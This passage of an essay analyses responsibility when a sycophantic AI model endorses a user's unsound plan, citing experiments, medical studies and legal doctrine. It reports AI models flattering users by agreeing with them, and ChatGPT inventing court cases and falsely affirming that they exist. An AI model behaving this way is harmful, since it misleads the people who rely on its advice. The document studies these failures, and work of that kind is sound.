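Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. They had already reported two of these, with 1,604 people, in 2025. In one of the three, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one designed not to be. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a quarrel and read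 a single reply. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference.

These results are more compatible than they seem, because a sycophantic adviser can easily be better than no adviser and still worse than a franker one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared having a sycophantic adviser with having none. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a franker one, which told participants in the imagined quarrels that they were in the wrong.

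Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that set out several perspectives without taking sides. Over three weeks of conversations, people with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than people whose AI challenged them, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other party in a conflict more than the neutral one did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the frank AI changing people's minds.

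How certain people feel is a poor guide to how much they have learned. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically why even a perfectly rational person can become more confident in a hunch without learning whether it is true. The person mentions the hunch to a chatbot, which picks examples that fit it. The person treats each example as a fresh observation of the world and becomes more confident. But the chatbot would have found fitting examples for a mistaken hunch too, so the examples are no evidence of whether the hunch is true. In the terms used above, the person assumes a likelihood ratio above 1 when the real ratio is 1.

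To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 as an AI gave them further examples. The rule was "three even numbers", but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the AI gave random sequences that fitted the true rule, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Most of that difference comes from the random sequences, which showed people that their guesses were wrong. The unmodified chatbot raised confidence only a little, but it kept people from seeing evidence against their guesses. There was no group without an AI, so we can't tell from this experiment how people would have done alone.

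The shop owner could make the same mistake. If she assumed the assistant was as good as the human reviewer at telling good decisions from bad ones, its yes would leave her 82% sure of the lease when she should be only 64% sure. If she then asked it twice more and counted each yes as coming from another independent reviewer, she would be about 98% sure. The real chance would have barely changed, because all the answers came from the same model using the same facts.

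None of these experiments reproduces her situation. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a few dollars at stake and had formed their leanings a minute earlier, while she was risking $200,000 on something she already wanted. Their average also covers every chat, including those in which the assistant raised doubts. Investigators mostly hear about conversations in which the assistant agreed and the decision led to a loss, and in those the pull towards the user's leaning was probably stronger than average.

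### Experts whose mistakes an AI confirmed

Medicine offers closer parallels because researchers can record a doctor's judgment before the AI gives its own, and later establish who was right. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls it "false confirmation" when an AI backs a human's mistake, and notes that such errors are very hard to detect, since neither the human nor the AI flags a problem.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 specialists look for early cancer in videos of the gullet. The specialists kept most of their wrong first judgments whether or not the AI agreed, but they corrected them less often when it did. They kept 79 of 84 (94%) when the AI made the same error, compared with 154 of 240 (64%) when the AI was right and so contradicted them.

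We can't conclude that the AI's agreement caused those 79 errors. The specialists might have kept them after a second look without AI, and the videos that mislead an AI may be the same ones that mislead people. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a study of tumour samples, comes closer to measuring influence. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were cancerous, then estimated again two weeks later with an AI's figure to refer to. When the AI's figure was close to their own wrong estimate, it had more than twice the weight of that estimate in their final answer (0.60 against 0.25). When it was far away, the two weights were about equal (0.43 against 0.47). These weights should be read with caution because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers a person followed. The paper also cites earlier research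 by Rosenbacke on ear infections, in which doctors almost never revised a wrong judgment that an AI had confirmed. Such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) tested an AI for eye disease and found that clinicians grew more confident when it agreed with them and less confident when it differed. Trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions when it disagreed, and experts changed 42.6%. So an agreeable assistant can affect a decision more by withholding doubts than by expressing agreement. The shop owner would have had a reason to stop if the assistant had raised doubts, but its agreement gave her a reason not to look further.

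In most of these medical studies, the AI gave its opinion without seeing the doctor's, whereas chatbot users usually give their own opinion first. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's wrong guess can steer the model's answer, which then seems to confirm the guess. Users like the shop owner face the same risk.

### How likely it is that the "yes" made the difference

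Suppose that 70 of every 100 owners in her position would sign without any endorsement, and that 85 of every 100 sign after the assistant endorses signing (the figures are invented). Then 70 of those 85 would have signed anyway, and the other 15, or about 18% of the 85, signed because of the endorsement. Epidemiologists call this share the *attributable fraction*. It equals (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, where p₁ is the rate of signing after an endorsement and p₀ is the rate without one.

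The 18% figure is right only if the two groups are alike except for the yes. If keener owners are more likely to ask in a way that gets a yes, they would have signed more often anyway, and 18% is too high. The yes must also never have put anyone off. If it made a few owners suspicious, it must have persuaded more than 15 others to produce the same totals. At most 30 of the 85 signatures, or 35%, can be due to the yes, because only 30 of every 100 owners would have stayed out without it. The fraction also describes a group, so it gives the chance for this owner only if nothing is known that sets her apart from the rest.

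Civil courts in England and the United States usually ask whether it is more likely than not that the loss would have been avoided without the fault. On group figures alone, that requires an attributable fraction above one half, which means the endorsement must more than double the rate of signing (p₁ > 2p₀). If 70 owners in 100 would sign anyway, it can't, and even if every owner signed after a yes, the fraction would be only 30 ÷ 100. Statistics of this kind can therefore never show that the yes probably made the difference for someone who was already inclined to go ahead.

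The doubling rule can produce odd results because it measures how confidently one can blame the AI for a particular error, not how many errors the AI caused. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities on chest X-rays when working without AI, and 20.7% to 33.0% when an AI wrongly reported that nothing was there. The attributable fraction is 87% to 92%, far above one half. The same radiologists raised false alarms in 51.4% of normal cases without AI, and in 80.5% to 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. This increase is larger in percentage points, but the attributable fraction is only 36% to 40% because the radiologists already raised so many false alarms without AI.

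In practice, the hard part is finding out how often people would make the same decision without the AI's endorsement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows a good way to do this. An AI suggested a diagnosis in every simulated consultation, but the doctor could see it in only some of them. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was visible and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden. The comparison puts the attributable fraction at about 29%, whereas a naive count would have blamed the AI for all 29 errors. The difference between the groups is small enough that chance could account for it. A software firm could run a similar trial by withholding its assistant's verdict from some customers and comparing their decisions with those of customers who see it.

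### What the assistant should have said

So far the comparison has been between an assistant that says yes and one that gives no endorsement. But an owner who complains about bad advice usually means that the assistant should have warned her. Suppose that only 40 of every 100 owners would sign after a clear warning (again an invented figure). The fraction becomes (85 − 40) ÷ 85, or 53%, which just passes the test. Only the standard for the assistant has changed, since the owner's conduct and the assistant's answer are the same as before.

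If her complaint is about sycophancy alone, the right comparison is with the answer she would have got without hinting at her hopes. Based on the replay figures, about half of the endorsements given after such hints would have been given anyway. If the rest would have been warnings, owners would have signed at a rate halfway between 85% and 40%, which is 62.5%, and the fraction is (85 − 62.5) ÷ 85, or about 26%. An investigator therefore has to settle what the assistant should have said before deciding whether its answer made the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments are more relevant to a complaint that the firm offered an adviser at all, and Cheng and colleagues' to a complaint that the adviser was not frank.

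Evidence about the particular owner, such as a deposit paid before she asked, can outweigh all these averages. If two other assistants had told her no and she kept asking until one agreed, she was looking for permission. If she had turned down a similar lease a year earlier after the same assistant advised against it, its agreement this time very likely affected her decision. The answer can also be mixed. Changhan Kim of Krafton pressed on after ChatGPT told him that the earnout was hard to cancel, so its opinion hardly controlled his aim, but the strategy it later gave him may well have shaped his methods. The owner may misremember how much she relied on the advice, just as she may misremember its wording.

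An assistant's agreement can also affect a decision without changing anyone's intentions, by leading the person to stop seeking other opinions. In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic AI were more likely than those with a neutral one to feel that they had talked about it enough. If the owner had meant to call her accountant but cancelled after the assistant agreed with her, the investigator should ask what the accountant would have told her. Even if the agreement didn't change how much she wanted the lease, it may have kept her from hearing a warning that would have stopped her.

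### Putting the two answers together

How informative the agreement was and how much it influenced the decision are both matters of degree, so formal measures of degrees of responsibility can help when dividing responsibility. For a first sorting, it is enough to ask whether the assistant's agreement was clearly better than no evidence and whether it probably changed what the decision's owner did. The next steps in the investigation depend on the combination of answers.

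| | The "yes" probably changed the decision | The "yes" probably did not change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The "yes" was informative** | The owner followed real evidence, which supports her excuse. If the lease was a good bet, the loss may be bad luck. If it was not, the investigator looks for what went wrong in this one answer, such as a missing fact. | The companies did not cause the loss. The yes still counts slightly in the owner's favour, because it suggests that her own judgment was reasonable. |
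| **The "yes" was not informative** | The companies have the most to answer for here, including whether sycophancy was a defect in the product. The owner's share depends on whether she should have known that the yes was worth little. | The decision was the owner's, and the yes neither caused the loss nor excuses it. The companies still have a fault to repair, since the next customer may be easier to persuade. |

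## Judging the user's reliance on the assistant

If the shop owner signed because of the assistant's "yes", which carried little information, her share of the responsibility depends on whether her reliance was reasonable. *Reliance* means acting on advice because someone gave it, and it is reasonable if a careful person in the same position could defend it.

Consulting an AI assistant is not careless in itself. A lecture published in August by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) argues that lawyers and judges have no choice but to adopt AI. An investigator therefore looks at how the owner used the assistant and what a careful owner would have done differently.

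### What makes reliance reasonable

A careful person checks an answer more thoroughly when there is more to lose. The lease committed the owner to $360,000 of rent over five years, and she could not undo it the next day if the answer turned out to be wrong, so she had much more reason to check than if she had asked what colour to paint the door.

Her own expertise also matters. She has run a shop, so she should have noticed if the assistant accepted a sales forecast that no new shop could meet. If she knew little about commercial leases, she could not have noticed that the assistant had overlooked a clause making her personally liable for the rent. But if she knew she lacked this expertise, she had a reason to ask someone who had it.

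If the user didn't mention that her sales had fallen for three quarters, she can't fairly blame the assistant for missing it, unless it could see her books or should have asked. Honest users often don't know which facts an adviser needs, so an omission counts heavily against her only if she knew the fact and could see that it mattered. That is likely for falling sales and less likely for an unusual repair clause on page 30.

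The shop owner may have worded her question in a way that invited agreement. Few people realise how much this matters, so a hopeful question from an ordinary customer is weak evidence of carelessness. It is stronger evidence if she kept rewording the question until the assistant agreed. What a careful user should know also changes over time. In his lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales includes "sycophantic agreement" among the known limitations of AI that bear on whether a director's trust was reasonable. A shop owner has fewer advisers than a company director, but she has less excuse for not knowing about this limitation in late 2026 than she would have had in early 2023.

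A warning counts more against the customer if it was specific and she saw it. A notice that AI can make mistakes leads her to expect occasional errors, not an assistant that approves most unsound plans. If a message beside the answer had told her that the assistant had not read the lease and that a lawyer should, ignoring it would be hard to defend. A disclaimer in terms of use that she never opened should count for much less.

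An investigator can compare the cost of a check with its value. In the invented example used earlier, a lease the assistant endorses has a 64% chance of being good. A good lease earns $150,000 on average and a bad one loses $50,000, so signing at once is worth 0.64 × $150,000 − 0.36 × $50,000, or $78,000. Suppose the owner could pay $500 to have the human reviewer from that example check the lease. The reviewer approves 90% of good leases and 30% of bad ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the assistant's, signing only with the reviewer's approval is worth 0.64 × 0.9 × $150,000 − 0.36 × 0.3 × $50,000, or $81,000. The check adds $3,000 in value and costs $500, so a careful owner would pay for it.

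However, she could work this out only if she knew how weak the assistant's approval was as evidence. If she thought the assistant was as good as the reviewer, she would believe the lease had an 82% chance of being a good bet. If the reviewer then rejected it, her estimate would fall to 39%, and signing would still make money on average. The check could not change her decision, so the $500 would seem wasted. Whether she was careless to skip it therefore depends partly on what the software firm had led her to believe about its assistant.

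Finally, the investigator asks whether she ignored contrary advice. If her accountant had seen the books and told her not to sign, she would need a better reason to prefer the assistant's answer than that she liked it. Graciela Dela Torre had this problem when she preferred ChatGPT's answer to her own lawyer's. According to the National Law Review, Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged her filings and falsely verified them, and that Nippon spent $300,000 defending against them. Australian law has a similar rule for company directors. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), which Bell quotes, Justice Lee explained that directors may rely on managers without checking until they know, or should know, of facts that make this unsafe, and must then enquire.

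One serious failing can outweigh several good answers, so these considerations can't simply be added up. An owner was somewhat careless if she signed a five-year lease without having anyone read it, even if she gave the assistant complete figures, asked a neutral question and had no contrary advice. If she signed it unread after hiding the falling quarterly figures from the assistant and overruling her accountant, her reliance was unreasonable, however confident the assistant sounded.

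### People who say "I was advised"

Courts have long heard from people who admit they did the wrong thing but say an adviser approved it. American legal rules protect some of these people, depending on what they and their advisers did. The rules mostly protect people from penalties or liability, whereas the shop owner is seeking compensation, so they are only a guide to her case.

In the *advice-of-counsel defence*, a defendant argues that a lawyer had approved the conduct. In *Markowski v. SEC* (1994), a federal appeals court required the defendant to show four things:

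1. The defendant told the lawyer all the relevant facts.
2. The defendant asked whether the conduct was legal.
3. The lawyer advised that it was.
4. The defendant relied on that advice in good faith.

The defence works by showing that the defendant did not mean to break the law, so it is little use where the law doesn't require intent.

An AI assistant almost certainly can't take the lawyer's place. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal defendant argued that his conversations with the chatbot Claude about his legal strategy were confidential, as talks with a lawyer are. Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026) explains that his lawyers had not directed him to use the chatbot. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected his argument, partly because a chatbot is not a lawyer, PYMNTS reports. The ruling concerned confidentiality, but it would be odd for a court to treat the same chatbot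 as a lawyer for this defence. A conversation with an assistant might still help show that a defendant honestly believed a plan was legal. It could also show the opposite, as Changhan Kim's messages about ChatGPT did in the Krafton case.

Company directors have broader protection. Under subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on any other person they reasonably believe to be an expert in the matter, if the company chose that person with reasonable care.

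The Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) shows how strong this protection is. Disney's directors had approved an employment contract for Michael Ovitz on the advice of a pay expert, Graef Crystal. According to the shareholders who sued, nobody had calculated what it would cost to dismiss Ovitz without fault on his part, and Crystal later regretted this. The court held that an expert's regret was not enough to defeat the directors' protection. The shareholders needed specific facts showing, for example, that the directors:

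- did not actually rely on the expert;
- relied in bad faith;
- could not reasonably have thought the advice was within the expert's competence;
- chose the expert carelessly;
- overlooked something so obvious that it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised; or
- made a decision so extreme that it amounted to waste or fraud.

An assistant does not fit the expert's role, because the statute refers to a "person". Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, finds that every case applying the protection so far has involved information from humans. If the shop were a Delaware corporation and its board approved the lease because the assistant endorsed it, section 141(e) would probably not protect the directors. They could, however, rely on a finance officer who used the assistant to prepare a report, then checked the report and presented it. Mondaq similarly describes a board as having to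 rely on the people who use and validate the AI. The directors might argue that the assistant's answer became a company record once somebody filed it, but that argument would let any board protect itself by saving a chat.

The Australian equivalent also requires directors to make an independent assessment of the advice. Bell asks how they could do this when they can't know what data or reasoning produced an AI's answer. This difficulty is real but easy to overstate, because directors can't directly observe a human expert's reasoning either, and they can still recalculate the figures, read the lease and ask what would change the recommendation. Bell's doubts are more convincing when directors simply adopt an AI's recommendation, since they have made no judgment of their own for the law to protect.

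The third protection, in American tax law, lets a taxpayer who underpays avoid certain penalties by showing reasonable cause and good faith. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court set out when reliance on an adviser is enough. The adviser must be a competent professional with sufficient expertise, and the taxpayer must provide the necessary and accurate information and actually rely on the adviser's judgment in good faith. The court added that reliance may be unreasonable if the adviser had a conflict of interest that the taxpayer knew or should have known about. Similarly, a user who knows that an assistant tends to be sycophantic has a reason to discount its approval.

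An assistant again does not qualify as a competent professional, and the tax regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of a "person" other than the taxpayer. The closest precedents involve tax-preparation software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who blamed such a program, because its results depend on what the user enters. But the wider test covers all the circumstances, especially how hard the taxpayer tried to get the tax right. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court excused a man who made an isolated mistake entering figures into his software. A taxpayer who asked an assistant, read the official guidance it pointed to and made an honest mistake could therefore have a reasonable case without claiming that the assistant was an adviser.

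There are good reasons for requiring a person under all three rules. A client can check a professional's licence and sue over bad advice, and the professional has something to lose by approving a bad plan. If an assistant's approval were enough, anyone could get legal protection in a few seconds, and could keep asking until they got it. If the assistant approved 80% of unsound plans, its approval would protect nearly as many careless people as careful ones. An ordinary customer can still be reasonable in using an assistant, but she has to defend her own conduct and can't rely on the adviser's status.

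### The lawyers who cited invented cases

The clearest rulings on relying on AI involve lawyers. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart injured his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, worked in state courts and had limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of super search engine. He first told it to "argue that" the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then repeatedly asked for supporting cases, which ChatGPT made up. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca read the resulting document for style, signed it and filed it on 1 March 2023.

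Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce them. Schwartz had been unable to find one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, but he prepared an affidavit attaching the text ChatGPT supplied. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases.

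Schwartz at first presented this exchange as if it had misled him. He later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already strongly suspected that the case was fake. Castel counted these changing explanations as evidence of bad faith. An assurance given in May could not have caused filings made in March and April. Even if Schwartz had asked earlier, he would only have been using ChatGPT to check its own output, although he knew of free websites where he could look up a case.

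Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca or the court first raised it. He therefore based his finding of bad faith on their failure to check, their avoidance of learning the truth, and their misleading statements.

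The decision rests on the rule that a professional can delegate the work of checking but not the responsibility for it. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after a reasonable inquiry. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". LoDuca had relied on a colleague of more than 25 years. That is a better reason for trust than most users of ChatGPT have, but it did not excuse him from checking. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), an English solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

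The warnings have not stopped the practice. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year. By 4 June 2026 the count was 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). These figures make it very hard for a lawyer today to claim, as Schwartz did, never to have imagined that a chatbot could invent a case. They don't show how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because nobody counts correct filings or unnoticed fakes.

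Courts have gone beyond small fines. In *Munir*, a November 2025 decision listed by Charlotin, a British tribunal referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator for citing one invented case and misrepresenting four others. Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts* describes an American case in which nobody at the firms involved had checked a brief. When a court-appointed official asked about two cases he could not find, the lawyers removed those two and left the other false citations in. He called their conduct "tantamount to bad faith". Lawyers who pay for a specialist legal tool still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of such tools' answers.

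After the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, the government argued that any unconstitutional sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument in May in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), because the government had chosen the tool and could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT". According to Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* (2026), government staff had given ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). They did not define DEI or read the grant applications, and ChatGPT flagged a study of whaling as related to DEI. The government also chose the words "at all", which probably made a yes more likely.

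### The case against stopping at the user

Rule 11 applies to the people who bring documents to court, so the judge in *Mata* had no reason to decide whether OpenAI was also at fault. The hundreds of sanctions against users are therefore very little evidence of how well the companies had behaved, and they don't show that the user is always responsible.

In a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person can become a moral crumple zone when they are blamed for a failure despite having had little control over how the system behaved, which protects the system and its makers.

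One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators acted on the belief that the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over suddenly, with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. In both cases, people made mistakes that the system's design had made more likely.

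A sycophantic "yes" can mislead in the same way as the light at Three Mile Island. It reflects what the user wants while appearing to report on the lease. The owner has no ready way to tell the difference, and a fluent, confident answer may make her less likely to look for one. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) points out that AI makes errors that people can't spot without the expertise and careful thought that AI is supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who could reliably tell good lease advice from bad would often not need to ask.

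The way a company sells an assistant can make this worse. If it advertises the assistant as a business adviser but disclaims all advice in the small print, it gains customers by encouraging reliance and then treats that reliance as their mistake. A company that wants customers to check every answer should tell them so where they will see it, and should not promise that they won't need to.

The companies' defenders reply that the owner had days or weeks to decide, unlike a pilot whose autopilot has just failed. She alone knew how her first shop was doing, how much she could afford to lose and what her accountant thought, and nobody else could sign the lease. Treating her as a victim of the software would ignore her ability to run her own business. It would also encourage users to withhold awkward facts from the assistant, since someone else would pay if the decision failed.

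Both arguments are partly right, since the owner controlled the decision and the companies controlled the quality of the advice. Fault should depend on who could have caught the particular mistake at a reasonable cost. If she left out the falling quarters, she could have caught that herself for free, and the argument about crumple zones does little to excuse her. If she gave full and honest figures to a product sold for judging such plans, and it approved a lease whose flaw only a specialist would see, most of the fault lies with the companies. She may still bear some for not spending $500 on a check, but that would not excuse the companies.

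Professionals are less convincing examples of crumple zones, because clients pay them partly to check. Schwartz could have discovered the truth in minutes. But an employee whose job is to approve an assistant's recommendations may have no realistic chance to check them. A hypothetical employee who must approve 200 in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If one of those approvals causes a loss, the employee's name will be on the record, although the employer set the number of approvals and the time allowed for them.

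## Judging the company that offered the assistant

The software firm put the assistant into the owner's accounting software and charged her for it, although the firm did not sign the lease and nobody there wrote the assistant's reply. Courts have long dealt with careless advice, and the questions they ask in those cases are the best guide to the firm's duty to her. The question of whether a faulty model is also a defective product mostly concerns the laboratory.

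### What human advisers owe

English law was slow to let people recover money lost through someone's careless words. That changed with *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963). An advertising agency was booking space on credit for a client, Easipower, and asked Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, through its own bank whether the client could pay. Heller replied, free of charge, that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower then went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that an adviser who accepts responsibility for an answer can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it, even without a contract or a fee. The agency still lost because Heller had given its answer "without responsibility".

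The American counterpart is section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many state courts follow. It applies to someone who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their business dealings and takes too little care in obtaining or passing it on. Only a limited group whom the supplier meant to guide can claim, and their reliance must be justifiable. The official commentary extends the rule to opinions on facts that both sides know. This matters here because "the lease is sound" is an opinion about facts the owner largely typed in herself.

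The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the first well-known ruling on a company's chatbot, divides the claim into five parts, all of which the claimant must prove:

1. The company owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused the loss.

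The standard of care depends on what the adviser claims to be. Under *Bolam v. Friern Hospital* (1957), an English professional is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way. *Bolitho* (1997) added that their practice must stand up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that *Bolam* still applies to clinicians who use AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that the same statement finds professionals may be negligent for using AI, or for not using it when a competent colleague would have.

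Courts hold people outside a profession to a different standard from its members. In *Philips v. William Whiteley* (1938), a customer developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears, and the court required the care of a reasonable jeweller, not that of a surgeon. A company that sells bookkeeping software with a chat window could argue that it, like the jeweller, should not be held to a professional's standard. That argument gets weaker the more the company advertises the software as a business adviser.

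Disclaimers do not always work as well as Heller's did. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that the chimneys had lost their support. The buyer relied on the report, and the chimneys later collapsed. The report disclaimed responsibility, but under a 1977 statute such a disclaimer stands only if it is reasonable, and the House of Lords held that this one was not. Among other things, the judges considered the parties' bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear or insure against the loss. In the lease case, these factors favor different sides. The owner could have hired a reviewer for $500, but the firm could insure against bad advice far more easily than she could. American courts tend to be more willing to enforce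 terms agreed between businesses.

### Auditors and fairness opinions

Some advisers are paid to confirm something a client has already done or wants to do, rather than to help the client choose. They are the closest human parallel to an assistant that endorses a plan.

An auditor checks accounts that a company has prepared, and the company pays the auditor, who may therefore be tempted to approve them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was criticized for also earning large consulting fees from it. To protect auditors' independence, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred them from selling many other services to the American public companies they audit.

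Courts have also limited who can sue an auditor. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), an investor had bought shares in a company relying on its audited accounts, and claimed that those accounts had overstated the profits. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty, because they had produced their report to help shareholders oversee the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. The judges considered whether an adviser knew who would use the advice and for what purpose, and whether that person was likely to act on it without further enquiry.

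A fairness opinion is a letter from an investment bank telling a company's board that the price in a proposed deal is fair. American boards began to ask for them routinely after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving a sale after a two-hour meeting with no proper valuation. Part of the bank's fee often depends on the deal going through, and a board that expects an unfavourable answer has little reason to ask for it in writing. A favourable letter can therefore be weak evidence, for much the same reason as a sycophantic assistant's approval. American rules require banks to disclose such fees in many opinions that shareholders will see. A bank that distorts its analysis can be liable. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of about $76 million against a bank that had lowered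 its valuation of an ambulance company while trying to win business from the buyer.

A software firm may have a similar interest in its assistant agreeing with customers if they are more likely to renew their subscriptions when it approves of their plans. But the shop owner had none of the protections that apply to the work of auditors and banks. Directors who commission a fairness opinion generally know what they are buying and have lawyers to explain it. The shop owner may have thought she was asking an open question, so the firm had more reason to tell her how often its assistant approves of users' plans.

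### Applying the five questions to the software firm

The firm probably owed the owner a duty of care if it offered the assistant as a source of business advice. She was a paying customer, and the reply went only to her and addressed a decision she had described, which makes it much more personal than an audit report. A duty would be more doubtful if the firm had described the assistant as a tool for finding invoices and she had asked about the lease anyway. Even then, the firm's knowledge could create one. If it knew from its logs that thousands of customers were asking about leases, and it let the assistant go on answering, it could hardly claim that it had never expected anyone to rely on the answers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that software updates could also support a duty of care on the part of an application's developer. A contract may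 settle much of this in advance. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out that contracts between AI providers and users often allocate the risk.

Her claim fails if the lease was a sound decision when she signed it, however carelessly the firm had built the product. If the assistant's answer was wrong, she must also show that the firm was careless, because good advisers are sometimes wrong. Nobody at the firm could have read every reply, so the investigator asks whether the firm tested the assistant on the decisions customers were bringing to it, and what it did with the results. Testing is far cheaper for the firm than for its customers. Suppose trying the assistant on a collection of old leases costs $50,000, and 1,000 customers a year ask about a lease (both figures are invented). The test costs the firm $50 per customer, but a customer who wanted the same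 information would have to spend the whole $50,000.

On the earlier invented figures, the assistant would endorse 890 of those 1,000 plans, and each of the 890 customers would gain $2,500 on average by paying for a $500 review before signing. If the firm published its test results and only one customer in ten responded by getting a review, those 89 customers would gain a total of $222,500. That is more than four times the cost of the test, so a firm that skipped it would find it hard to argue that it had been careful. Judge Learned Hand compared precautions with risks in a similar way in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), asking whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

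The shop owner may still recover some damages even if she was partly careless in relying on the assistant. Contributory negligence is a defence that reduces damages when claimants are partly to blame. Mills & Reeve report the Taskforce's view that it should remain available for harm involving AI, although courts are less likely to find non-commercial users negligent. The owner used the assistant for business, so she has less of that protection.

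The last part is causation. If the firm should have made its assistant warn her, the chance that its failure changed her decision is 53% on the earlier figures, just enough for a civil court. She might still not recover the full $200,000. In the *SAAMCO* case (1996), Lord Hoffmann imagined a mountaineer whose doctor carelessly tells him that his bad knee is fit. He goes on a climb that he would otherwise have cancelled, and suffers an injury that has nothing to do with the knee. The doctor is not liable for that injury. Similarly, suppose the assistant overlooked an unaffordable rent, but the shop closed because a burst water main shut the street for a year. The firm's mistake led her to sign, but the loss came from a different risk. An adviser who takes charge of the whole decision can be liable for more of the loss than an adviser who supplies a single piece of information, which gives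 firms a legal reason to prefer information to endorsements.

### Whether users should have checked for themselves

Companies often argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, so users should check its answers. Air Canada made a version of this argument in *Moffatt*. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price, and the airline refused a partial refund.

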